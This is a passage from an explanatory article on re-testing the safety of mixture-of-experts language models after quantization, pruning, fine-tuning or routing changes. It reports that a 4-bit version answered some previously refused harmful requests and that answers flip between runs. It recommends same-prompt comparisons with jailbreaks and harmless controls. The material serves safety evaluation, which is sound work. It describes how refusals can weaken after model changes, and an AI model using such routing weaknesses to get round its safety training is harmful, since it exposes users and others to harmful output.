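At 4 bits, the refusal rate rose slightly, but the model answered 19 of the 120 requests it had refused before and refused 22 that it had previously answered.

### Retesting after a change

Evaluators should test safety again after any change to a model's experts, routers or precision, including a fact edit that shifts the routing. A safety result for the original checkpoint doesn't cover a fine-tuned, pruned or quantized version, and good accuracy after the change doesn't show that the model is still safe. The new test should use the same software, precision and number of active experts that users will get.

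The most useful way to compare the two versions is to give both the same plain requests and jailbreaks and check the answers one by one. The test should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would look safe. Evaluators should also run the original model more than once. When Potraghloo's team reran Qwen1.5-MoE with the prompts in a different order, 20 of the 472 answers changed between safe and harmful, although the total number of harmful answers changed by only two.

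Testing a safety-trained model with the routing it used before that training can show whether the training changed the weak experts or only stopped the router from selecting them. This test requires access to the model's internals, but the basic before-and-after comparison does not. Potraghloo and colleagues report that generating and judging 1,416 responses takes minutes on a single processor.
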